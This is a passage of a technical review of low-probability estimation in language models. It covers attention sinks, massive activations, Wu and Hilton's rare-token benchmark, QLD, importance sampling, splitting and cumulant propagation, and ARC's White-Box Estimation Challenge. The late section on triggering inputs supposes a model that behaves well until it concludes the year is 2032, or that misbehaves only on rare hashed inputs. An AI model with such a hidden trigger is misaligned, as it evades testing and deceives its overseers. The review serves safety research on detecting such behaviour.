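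Other affected tokens are harder to handle. In LLaMA2-7B, they include the first full stop or line break, but its position depends on the text, and some texts have neither. In Mixtral, "and" and "of" can also have massive activations. An estimator would need the probability of each arrangement of these tokens, and would have to account for how each arrangement changes the attention of later tokens.

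Treating massive activations as constants takes less work. In the experiment that replaced them with their averages, perplexity and benchmark accuracy hardly changed, which supports the approximation for typical behaviour. But those metrics are averages over ordinary text, and a constant could still be wrong on the inputs that produce a rare output. In Llama 3 8B, 300 vocabulary items do not produce massive activations in first position. Most exceptions of this kind are rare characters, so they hardly affect perplexity on normal text. But if the first token is drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, 0.23% of inputs start with one of these 300 items, which is too many to ignore when estimating a probability of one in a million.

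The sink's attention weight varies even if its value is constant. A better estimator would propagate the weight as random and fix only the value, but doing this accurately requires propagating covariances through softmax, which is an unsolved problem.

### Changing the architecture

Qiu and colleagues multiplied each attention head's output by gates between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's hidden state. They compared models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token.

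| Model | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

Gating the output nearly removes both massive activations and attention sinks, and it improves predictions. Gating the values removes most of the massive activations but leaves a substantial sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reproduced the main result in their 7-billion-parameter model, where a gate on each output coordinate reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found less benefit in a small pilot experiment, where a gate reduced the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 but reduced the attention on sinks by only 17%, which was within the variation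 between training runs.

Kim and colleagues examined a gated model with about a billion parameters and compared each layer's attention output before and after the gate. The gate weakened patterns across positions more when they matched the sink columns of the attention matrix. But the researchers averaged over the coordinates of each text, so their results don't show how much the output varies between texts.

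Gating may not make the output much closer to Gaussian. The gates in Qiu and colleagues' best model averaged 0.116, and most were near zero. If a head's output were Gaussian with mean zero, and an independent gate were 1 on 11.6% of inputs and 0 on the rest, their product would have a kurtosis of 3/0.116 ≈ 26, almost as high as in the example of a head that switches between a sink and an informative token. However, an estimator could condition on the gate without going through softmax, because the gate is an explicit function of the current token's hidden state.

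Learned sink terms replace the first token as the attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every attention head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that don't depend on the text. The massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. Adding a learned token at the start of each text did not remove the massive activations. However, Xiao and colleagues found that such a token lets a small model run on long texts with that token as its only sink.

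The extra value vector is exactly constant, so an estimator can treat it as a bias without introducing error. But attention weight can still shift between the learned term and the real tokens, and the variance from that shift remains.

### Recent open models

Many recent open models still have massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 8B and 14B. Mao and colleagues found them in Ministral-3-3B and QwQ-32B. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, according to Kim and colleagues, so the newest Qwen models may differ considerably from earlier ones.

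*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that sinks form in Gemma's early layers and strengthen in later ones, while in Llama they are already at full strength in the first layer measured. Qwen3.6 repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states, so an estimator would need a separate sink weight for each layer.

GPT-OSS needs different treatment because some of its layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token is outside that window, its attention weight in those layers is exactly zero, but later layers with full attention can still use it as a sink.

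## Tail probabilities in trained language models, 2024 to 2026

An error in spread or shape that hardly matters near the mean can change a tail probability by orders of magnitude. The table gives the probability that a variable exceeds its mean by a given number of estimated standard deviations. The Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian, has five degrees of freedom here and variance equal to the estimated variance.

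| Distance above the mean | Gaussian estimate | Gaussian, true standard deviation 10% larger | Student-t, same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.00014 | 0.0018 |
| 6 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 |

A Gaussian estimate of the tail probability is fairly close at two standard deviations, whether the standard deviation is off by 10% or the distribution is really a Student-t. At six, the estimate is 25 times too low with the 10% error and about 290,000 times too low with the Student-t. For a Gaussian, a small relative error ε in the standard deviation changes the probability of exceeding z standard deviations by a factor of roughly e^(εz²), so a 1% error changes it by about 4% at two standard deviations and by over 40% at six.

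In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that such small probabilities matter because they can rise a lot when the inputs change. A model might behave badly on one in a billion of the inputs its developers test, but much more often once people use it.

### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton built the first benchmark for low probability estimation in language models. They used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, a residual stream of 512 coordinates and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. In the benchmark, it always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input.

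The inputs come from eight distributions, each of which draws each token independently. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another random English words, a third Python tokens ending with a colon, and a fourth "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular target token, such as "tree" after a string of random hexadecimal characters.

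For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured those probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, but limited each estimation method to about the computation of 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that much computation, plain sampling would give an estimate of zero about half the time for a token of probability 10⁻⁵ and almost always for one of 10⁻⁹.

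The measured probabilities also contain sampling error. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about 4.3 times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷ the standard error is 5%. This noise is small compared with the methods' errors, which are often a factor of a hundred or more.

The set-up is much simpler than the failures that motivate it. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the research, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, acknowledges that a developer worried about one particular token could just filter it out. Harmful behaviour would more likely involve long outputs or a series of actions. The summary suggests that one could still define such behaviour formally, for example by asking a second model whether the first one's code contains bugs.

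### Fitting a Gaussian to the margin

Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to sampled activations or logits and reads the rare event's probability off the fit. The simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records the target token's logit minus the highest logit on each sampled input. It computes the mean and standard deviation of this margin, treats the margin as Gaussian, and estimates the probability that it reaches zero. If the margin has mean −12 and standard deviation 2.5, zero is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. (The published version uses a slightly different formula that is close to this one in the tails.)

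The main problem here is the Gaussian assumption, not sampling error. The margin can't be Gaussian, because it is never positive and equals exactly zero whenever the target wins. There is no particular reason to expect a Gaussian fitted to ordinary inputs to give the right probability of the target winning. If the margin were Gaussian, 65,536 samples would determine its mean and standard deviation precisely enough that an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would typically be off by only about 10%.

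Gaussian Logit Difference scored barely better than a constant guess. Wu and Hilton had also tried modelling the logits themselves as Gaussian, but Hilton says the tails didn't match the Gaussian that described the body of the distribution. They did find it useful in that attempt to split each vector of logits into two parts, and they kept this step when they dropped the Gaussian.

### Recombining samples

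Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones. It uses the model's final hidden vector, which one last matrix converts into logits, and has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs, record the final hidden vector each time, and whiten these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token. This gives a direction d.
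3. Split each sampled vector into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it. Because of the whitening, a and b are uncorrelated.
4. Combine the a from every sample with the b from every sample, and report the fraction of the n² combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 samples, there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the real runs used to measure the probabilities. Checking them one by one would take too long. Because the logits are linear in the hidden vector, for a fixed b the target has the highest logit when a lies in a single interval. Once the a's are sorted, those in the interval can be counted without testing each one. The computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, n, instead of n².

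Suppose the model outputs the target only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 1,000. If a and b are independent, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and 65,536 samples will probably include no input where both are large. But about 66 samples will have a large a, and about 66 will have a large b. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion combinations, and both values are large in about 66 × 66 = 4,356 of them, which gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶.

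Recombination helps much less if the output depends almost entirely on a. If the target requires a value of a that occurs on one input in a million, the 65,536 sampled values of a probably don't include it, and pairing them with different b's can't produce it. The Alignment Research Center therefore lists two conditions for the method to perform well, that a and b are independent and that both contribute about equally to the output.

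### Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent

Whitening guarantees only that a and b are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, let x be standard normal. The covariance of x and |x| is zero because positive and negative values of x cancel. Both exceed 3 exactly when x does, which has probability 0.00135. Since |x| exceeds 3 with probability 0.0027, treating the two as independent gives 0.00135 × 0.0027 = 0.0000036, which is 370 times too low.

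Adding the two numbers, as QLD adds its two parts, leads to a similar error. The sum x + |x| exceeds 6 with probability 0.00135, since x must again exceed 3. If we instead add x to the absolute value of a different sample, the probability is only about 0.00002.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a equals +5 on one input in 1,000, −5 on a different one in 1,000 and zero otherwise, and b takes the same values equally often but is never nonzero on the same input as a. The two are uncorrelated. Recombining them as if they were independent gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ that both equal 5, although this never happens.

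More samples don't remove this kind of error, because they only bring the estimate closer to the probability the event would have if a and b were independent.

### Searching for inputs instead

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution under which the target appears more often. To correct for the change, it weights each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its new one.

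Suppose the target appears only when the last two tokens are a particular pair, and each of the two has probability 1/10,000. The true probability is then 10⁻⁸. If the new distribution raises each to 1/10, the target appears in 1% of samples, and each success is weighted by (0.0001/0.1)² = 10⁻⁶. The average is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, the true probability. 65,536 samples would give about 655 successes and a typical error of 4%. Plain sampling would need about 60 billion samples for the same accuracy.

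Wu and Hilton tested two ways to choose the new distribution:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, on average. It makes helpful tokens more likely but still draws every position independently.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) makes whole inputs more likely if they give the target a high logit. It moves through the space of inputs by replacing one token at a time, and uses gradients to propose replacements.

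The difference matters when tokens interact. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token helps by itself, so ITGIS has little basis for favouring any token. MHIS can still favour inputs where the two match.

In the original results, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models are less linear and respond more to combinations of tokens. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Wu (2025) reports that activation extrapolation did much better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling.

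Importance sampling might have beaten activation extrapolation by a wider margin with more advanced samplers. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such samplers may have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS, and says its researchers didn't implement them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

Later research has applied sampling to more realistic outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for generating rare outputs, estimating their probability and analysing the error, using full text completions instead of single tokens. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often repeated sampling from a fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. They modify the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change by importance sampling. In these problems, much or all of the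 randomness comes from how the model samples its output, so the results don't show which method is best when the input is random.

### How the scoring affects the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate.

The loss is zero for a correct estimate and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, so someone uncertain about the probability minimizes their expected loss by reporting the average of their beliefs about it. The Alignment Research Center's summary inverts the ratio, which would lose this property and penalize overestimates more.

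An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no successful input. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on other tokens whose true probabilities they knew.

Because of this adjustment, the original ranking shows how well each method's estimates track the true probabilities after correction, not how accurate the uncorrected estimates are. If a method's estimates are always ten times too high, setting a to 0.1 removes the error. If a method often returns zero, b replaces those zeros with a reasonable guess. This correction requires knowing the true probabilities.

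*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, makes this objection and replaces the loss with a family of losses that stay finite at zero. One setting in the family gives almost equal penalties to an overestimate and an underestimate that are off by the same factor. Another is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the penalty for a single error under each setting, omitting the small adjustment that keeps the loss finite.

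| Error in the estimate | Near-symmetric loss | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator based on splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more likely ones. Let s be the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so the target has the highest logit when s exceeds zero. The probability of this equals the probability that s exceeds a low threshold, times the probability that it exceeds a higher one given that it exceeded the first, and so on up to zero.

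The method starts with 2,000 sampled activation vectors. It keeps the 40% with the highest s, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy at random for 900 steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the threshold for that 40%. It then repeats the procedure with a higher threshold. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.4, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

Webb and colleagues used splitting on image classifiers in 2019, changing the image itself. Text is harder because one can't change a token slightly. Parulekar and Liu instead move the final hidden vector, but the vectors they reach may not correspond to any real text. QLD's synthetic vectors may not either.

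The random moves have to follow some distribution of activations, called the prior. Parulekar and Liu whiten the activations and give each coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. They chose it because transformer activations have heavy tails and outlier dimensions. In matched tests, a Gaussian prior had a median loss 5.12 times higher than the Student-t prior.

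Heavier tails may not be the only reason for this improvement. In the published algorithm, each Student-t has scale 1 and therefore variance 5/3, while the whitened activations and the Gaussian prior have variance 1. The table shows how much this difference in variance could matter for a sum of 512 whitened coordinates with equal weights whose squares add up to 1.

| Prior on the coordinates | Variance of the sum | Probability that the sum exceeds 6 |
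|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Independent Student-t's | 1.67 | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Joint Student-t with a shared random scale | 1.67 | 0.0009 |

Summing 512 independent terms removes most of the heavy tails, so nearly all of the increase in the second row comes from the larger variance. But if the coordinates share a scale, they are all large on the same inputs, and the sum keeps its heavy tails.

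Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their prior still assumes independence. They argue that the prior makes this assumption explicit and easier to replace, whereas QLD builds it into the recombination step.

### The ranking reverses

The next table gives average losses over the eight distributions, without Wu and Hilton's correction. Lower is better.

| Method | Near-symmetric loss: 1, 2 and 4 layers | Loss that penalizes underestimates more: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
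|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 7.9, 2,017, 857 |
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

QLD beats both importance-sampling methods here, the opposite of the original result. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its estimates, but the treatment of zeros probably matters more. In the right-hand column, an estimate of zero incurs a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. These averages therefore depend heavily on how often a method estimates zero and on the constant that keeps the loss finite.

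Splitting has the lowest near-symmetric loss for the 1- and 4-layer models and nearly ties with QLD for the 2-layer model. The near tie is due to the hexadecimal distribution, where splitting has a loss of 273 and QLD 66. Over the other seven distributions, splitting averages 19 and QLD 52.

When underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, QLD scores best at every size. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to QLD's tendency to overestimate, which helps it avoid the largest penalties. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer a method that overestimates, but might not if they have to investigate every alarm.

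QLD also severely underestimates some probabilities. The true probabilities are at least about 10⁻⁹ and no estimate can exceed 1, so an overestimate can produce a loss of at most about 20 in the right-hand column. QLD's averages of 2,017 and 857 are far above that limit. Most of the severe underestimates come from the hexadecimal distribution, where QLD's average loss was about 14,600 for the 2-layer model and 6,750 for the 4-layer model.

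None of these estimates is accurate in absolute terms. A method would get a near-symmetric loss of 47 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 650, and a loss of 17 if the factor were about 110. A few very bad estimates can raise the average a lot, so the typical error is probably smaller.

Which method does better also depends on how rare the target is. These are the near-symmetric losses for the 4-layer model:

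| True probability | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 95 | 19 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 72 | 16 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 45 | 12 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 33 | 20 |
| Above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 | 31 |

QLD gets steadily worse as the target gets rarer, and in Parulekar and Liu's plots it overestimates most in the deepest tail. One would expect this if recombination creates activation vectors that real inputs rarely or never produce, because the rarer the true event, the larger the share of QLD's successes that could come from such vectors. Parulekar and Liu don't test this explanation directly.

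The methods also use different amounts of computation. Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target, and performs over a hundred times as many arithmetic operations as ITGIS. Extra samples wouldn't remove the error from QLD's independence assumption, but importance sampling might find successful inputs it missed if it were given more computation.

### Underestimates on hexadecimal text

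Parulekar and Liu looked more closely at the hexadecimal inputs, where splitting sometimes gives estimates thousands of times too low. For 12 target tokens in the 2-layer model, they counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low under different priors. There were eleven with a Gaussian prior. With independent Student-t coordinates, there were six at ten degrees of freedom, one at five and none at three. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, but also a larger variance in this set-up, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

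Replacing the independent coordinates with a joint Student-t distribution, also with five degrees of freedom, removed the one remaining failure. This is a cleaner test of independence because each coordinate keeps the same variance. However, the result depends on a single token out of 12, with one run per token.

The other possible cause is that the random moves don't explore the activation space well enough. Parulekar and Liu found little sign of this. In the runs they examined, the score s stopped depending on its earlier values within about 9 to 13 steps, and each round has 900 steps. They conclude that the mismatch between the prior and the real activations is the more likely cause.

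Repeated runs would not reveal such a mismatch, because they all use the same prior and so agree with each other. When Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on the same token, the estimates usually agreed to within about 25%, while errors differed between tokens by factors of five to over a thousand.

### When nobody can find a triggering input

Importance sampling gives a nonzero estimate only if it finds an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton argue that this may be impossible in the cases that matter most. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function whose outputs look random and are practically impossible to trace back to an input. Suppose the model misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with 40 zeros in binary. Finding such an input would take about a trillion attempts, and gradients would not help the search. If we treat the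 hash as random, we can estimate the probability as 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹², without searching for such an input.

Hilton gives a less artificial example, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates in some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. With a good estimator, the tester could randomize the details they are unsure about, such as the president's name, and estimate the probability of misbehaviour over the whole distribution. Only a few of the possible combinations would need to be convincing.

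This is a good argument for estimating without search, but it doesn't directly support QLD or splitting in their current form, because both fit the final hidden vector on ordinary samples. Suppose three neurons in an early layer each detect one sign that the year is 2032, and each is active on one input in 1,000. A later neuron switches on only when all three are active, and only that neuron affects the output. If the three are independent, the later neuron switches on for one input in a billion. In 65,536 samples, each early neuron is active about 66 times, but the later neuron is almost certainly never active. The sampled final vectors then contain no information about the trigger, so neither a recombination nor a fitted prior can account for it.

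An estimator that works layer by layer could determine from the weights what happens when all three neurons are active, and multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻⁹. Hilton says he hopes for this kind of algorithm, and that it would use the intermediate layers much more than QLD does. It would still have to account for the correlations between the three neurons. If they all respond to the same evidence about the date, they are active on the same inputs, and the true probability is close to one in 1,000, about a million times higher than the estimate.

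## Higher cumulants, and separating learned structure from randomness, 2026

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a layer-by-layer estimator of the kind Hilton hopes for, though only for networks with random weights. It uses cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to statistics of third order and above. Christiano and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 for arithmetic circuits. On shallow, wide random networks, the estimator is far more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. Its guarantees don't cover trained networks, and the plan for extending it to them is to separate what a network has learned from what is still random in its weights.

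### Statistics beyond the covariance

The third cumulant of X, Y and Z comes from splitting the average of their product over every way of grouping the three variables:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

Here κ of one variable is its mean, and κ of two variables is their covariance. The last term is therefore the part of the average left after accounting for the means and covariances. Higher cumulants follow the same rule with more groupings.

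For example, let X and Y be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. All three means and all three covariances are zero, but XYZ is always 1, so the third cumulant is 1. If two classes differ only in the sign of a product of three such coordinates, the third cumulant is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Covariance propagation discards the third cumulant, so it can't tell these classes apart.

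Cumulant propagation keeps all cumulants up to a chosen order K. With K = 2 it is a form of covariance propagation, and with K = 1 it is mean propagation with one shared number for spread. A layer of width n has nᵏ cumulants of order k, counting each ordering of the neurons separately. At width 256, there are 65,536 cumulants of order 2, 16.8 million of order 3 and 4.3 billion of order 4.

The linear part of a layer is still easy, and exact for any distribution. The third cumulants of the pre-activations are

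κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) = Σ wᵢₐ wⱼᵦ wₖ꜀ κ(xₐ, xᵦ, x꜀),

summed over a, b and c. This is the covariance formula WΣWᵀ with a third copy of the weight matrix.

### The nonlinear step

For the nonlinearity, Wu and colleagues use Hermite polynomials. The first five are 1, u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and u⁴ − 6u² + 3. If u is standard normal, any two of them are uncorrelated and all but the first average to zero. Cutting a Hermite expansion short therefore gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. For a ReLU it begins

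ReLU(u) = 0.399 + 0.5u + 0.1995(u² − 1) − 0.0166(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) + …

The cubic term is missing because its coefficient is zero. Apart from the factorials, these are the same coefficients as in Wright and colleagues' series for the covariance.

The expansion shows how the shape of a pre-activation's distribution affects the average activation. If u has mean 0 and variance 1 but is not Gaussian, the terms in u and u² − 1 still average to zero, while u⁴ − 6u² + 3 averages to the excess kurtosis, which here equals the fourth cumulant. To fourth order, the ReLU's mean output is therefore 0.399 − 0.0166 × the excess kurtosis.

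The Laplace distribution, shaped like two exponential curves back to back, has an excess kurtosis of 3. Treating the input as Gaussian gives an estimate of 0.399, while the exact value is 0.354. The corrected estimate is 0.349, which removes about 90% of the error.

Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for the joint cumulants of several neurons' outputs. Each term is a product of Hermite coefficients and cumulants of the pre-activations, and the formula includes only terms whose cumulants link all the neurons together.

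### When the same neuron appears twice

The expansion has to stop somewhere, which causes a problem for cumulants that include the same neuron more than once. The simplest of these is the variance.

For two different neurons in a wide random network, the correlation ρ is small, so the terms in the series for their output covariance shrink quickly. At a width of 10,000, the second term is typically 0.3% of the first, so dropping it adds little error.

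Setting ρ = 1 in the same series gives the variance. The first term is 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341, so using only the first term gives an estimate that is 27% too low at any width. This error carries over to the next layer.

Wu and colleagues avoid it by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. The expansion of ReLU², for instance, gives the average squared activation directly, and subtracting the squared mean gives the exact variance for a Gaussian pre-activation. For order 3, they estimate the covariance of X² and Y, then use

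κ(X,X,Y) = Cov(X²,Y) − 2κ(X)κ(X,Y).

When K is odd, they also track one number from the next order up. For K = 1 this number is the sum of all the variances, which is enough because a neuron with many random weights takes a little variance from every activation, so its variance depends almost entirely on the total. For K = 3 it is the sum of κ(Xᵢ,Xᵢ,Xⱼ,Xⱼ) over all pairs, which roughly measures whether squared activations rise and fall together across the layer. They rise together when the input vector is unusually long.

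When Wu and colleagues removed both changes, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider, and the method could not compete with sampling.

### Error, computation and premises

With both changes, the mean squared error is O(1/nᴷ), meaning at most a constant times 1/nᴷ for large n. Doubling the width therefore divides the error by about 4 at K = 2 and by about 8 at K = 3.

The basic method takes on the order of nᴷ⁺¹ operations per layer. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the highest-order cumulants in a factorized form, which saves a factor of n without changing the answer. At K = 3, the factorized method takes on the order of n³ operations per layer, as do n ordinary runs. Reaching an error of 1/n³ by sampling takes about n³ runs. At width 256, that is 256 runs for the factorized method and 16.8 million for sampling, but the constant factors are large. In one test with four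 layers, the factorized method at K = 3 used as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs.

K must be a whole number, so the method sometimes computes more than a given tolerance requires, which makes the guarantee across all tolerances weaker. The factorized method is faster than sampling by a factor of n if the target error is of order 1/n² or smaller.

The proof assumes that the weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. It holds the depth fixed as the width grows, and it requires the activation functions to be polynomials, though experiments with ReLU, GELU and tanh gave similar results. It bounds only the average error over draws of the weights, so the bound does not apply to a particular network that someone has chosen or trained.

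The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8 at K = 3 and by 16 at K = 4, while the error from sampling with a fixed number of runs would not grow.

In the paper's experiments at width 256, the factorized versions lost their advantage over sampling as depth increased. For the same amount of arithmetic, with 2 hidden layers their error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's, and with 4 it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With 8, they became worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K can increase the error.

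These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues did the research, says its implementation often takes more wall-clock time than sampling because its researchers did not seriously try to optimize it.

### Rare events in random networks

To test estimates of rare-event probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used K = 3 and compared the result with an estimate from 5,695 samples, which takes a similar amount of arithmetic.

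For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. A sampling run would include such an event only about 1% of the time, and its relative error would be about 1,000%, which is worse than always guessing zero. Sampling would need about 6.3 million samples to reach a 30% error. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

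This task is much easier than estimating rare outputs of language models. The pre-activation before the threshold is close to Gaussian, and low-order cumulants describe its small deviations well.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these algorithms. ARC is betting on an approach in which researchers first find good methods for random networks and then learn how to adapt them with each step of training. It says that even the first part is incomplete.

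Participants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of each neuron over standard Gaussian inputs. According to AIcrowd, the platform running the contest, any method is allowed, including sampling. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. That share has a lower limit so that an inaccurate method can't win by using very little compute. The final ranking uses networks that participants have not seen.

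AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the sizes below. The prizes total at least $150,000.

| Phase | Width | Layers | Depth ÷ width | Budget in arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

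An ordinary run takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so in every phase the budget covers about 65,000 runs.

*Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), written by a contest participant, is the most detailed public account of cumulant methods at that depth. Henry reports his own measurements and says that an AI model proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text. On 40 of the contest's networks, ARC's order-2 method had an average mean squared error of 6.28 × 10⁻⁵. Henry's sampling-based estimator had an average of 1.61 × 10⁻⁶, about 39 times lower.

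The two methods didn't use the same amount of computation, though, since covariance propagation takes only about as much arithmetic as 2 × 256 = 512 runs, less than 1% of the budget. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), the later version of a survey of other participants' write-ups that Henry published under his forum name, estimates that a single run's output has a variance of 0.0405. By that estimate, the mean of 512 independent samples would have a mean squared error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, slightly worse than covariance propagation. At depth 32, covariance propagation is therefore roughly as accurate as plain sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. Sampling wins the contest because, unlike covariance propagation, it can use the rest of the budget to reduce its error.

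Depth also makes sampling easier. The weights keep the mean square of each layer's activations near 1, so a variance of 0.04 means the outputs hardly depend on the input after 32 layers.

### How errors build up over 32 layers

Treating pre-activations as Gaussian causes little error in any one layer. When Henry calculated the last layer from the true means and covariances of its inputs, the error was 1.16 × 10⁻⁶. The full 32-layer calculation had an error 52 times as large. He then reset some of the statistics to their true values at every layer boundary.

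| Statistics reset to their true values | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Means | 1.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Variances | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Full covariance matrix | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Correcting the means removes almost all the error, but correcting only the covariances increases it. Henry concludes that errors in the covariances partly cancel errors in the means, so correcting only the covariances removes that cancellation. Corrections based on the true higher cumulants also raised the error of the whole calculation, from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, even though they greatly reduced the error of a single step.

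Fitting each layer's correction to the estimates that the corrected earlier layers produce did reduce the error, by a factor of about 8.4, to 7.45 × 10⁻⁶. The corrections use 512 coefficients fitted on 40 other random networks. The method now involves sampling, because the corrections use statistics from 4,096 runs, and it is still less accurate than Henry's sampling estimator.

Henry's measurements also show how far the neurons in a deep random network are from independent. He computed the effective number of directions in each layer's covariance matrix, which is the square of the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It fell from 128 in the first layer to 5.2 in the last. If all 256 neurons have equal variance, these numbers correspond to typical correlations of 0.06 and 0.43. The first-layer correlation is 1/√256, as the theory of wide networks predicts, but the last-layer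 correlation is about seven times as large, even though the network is untrained.

According to the first version of the survey *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant found that the gain from third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. Going to fourth order required more memory than the 122 gigabytes available on the machine.

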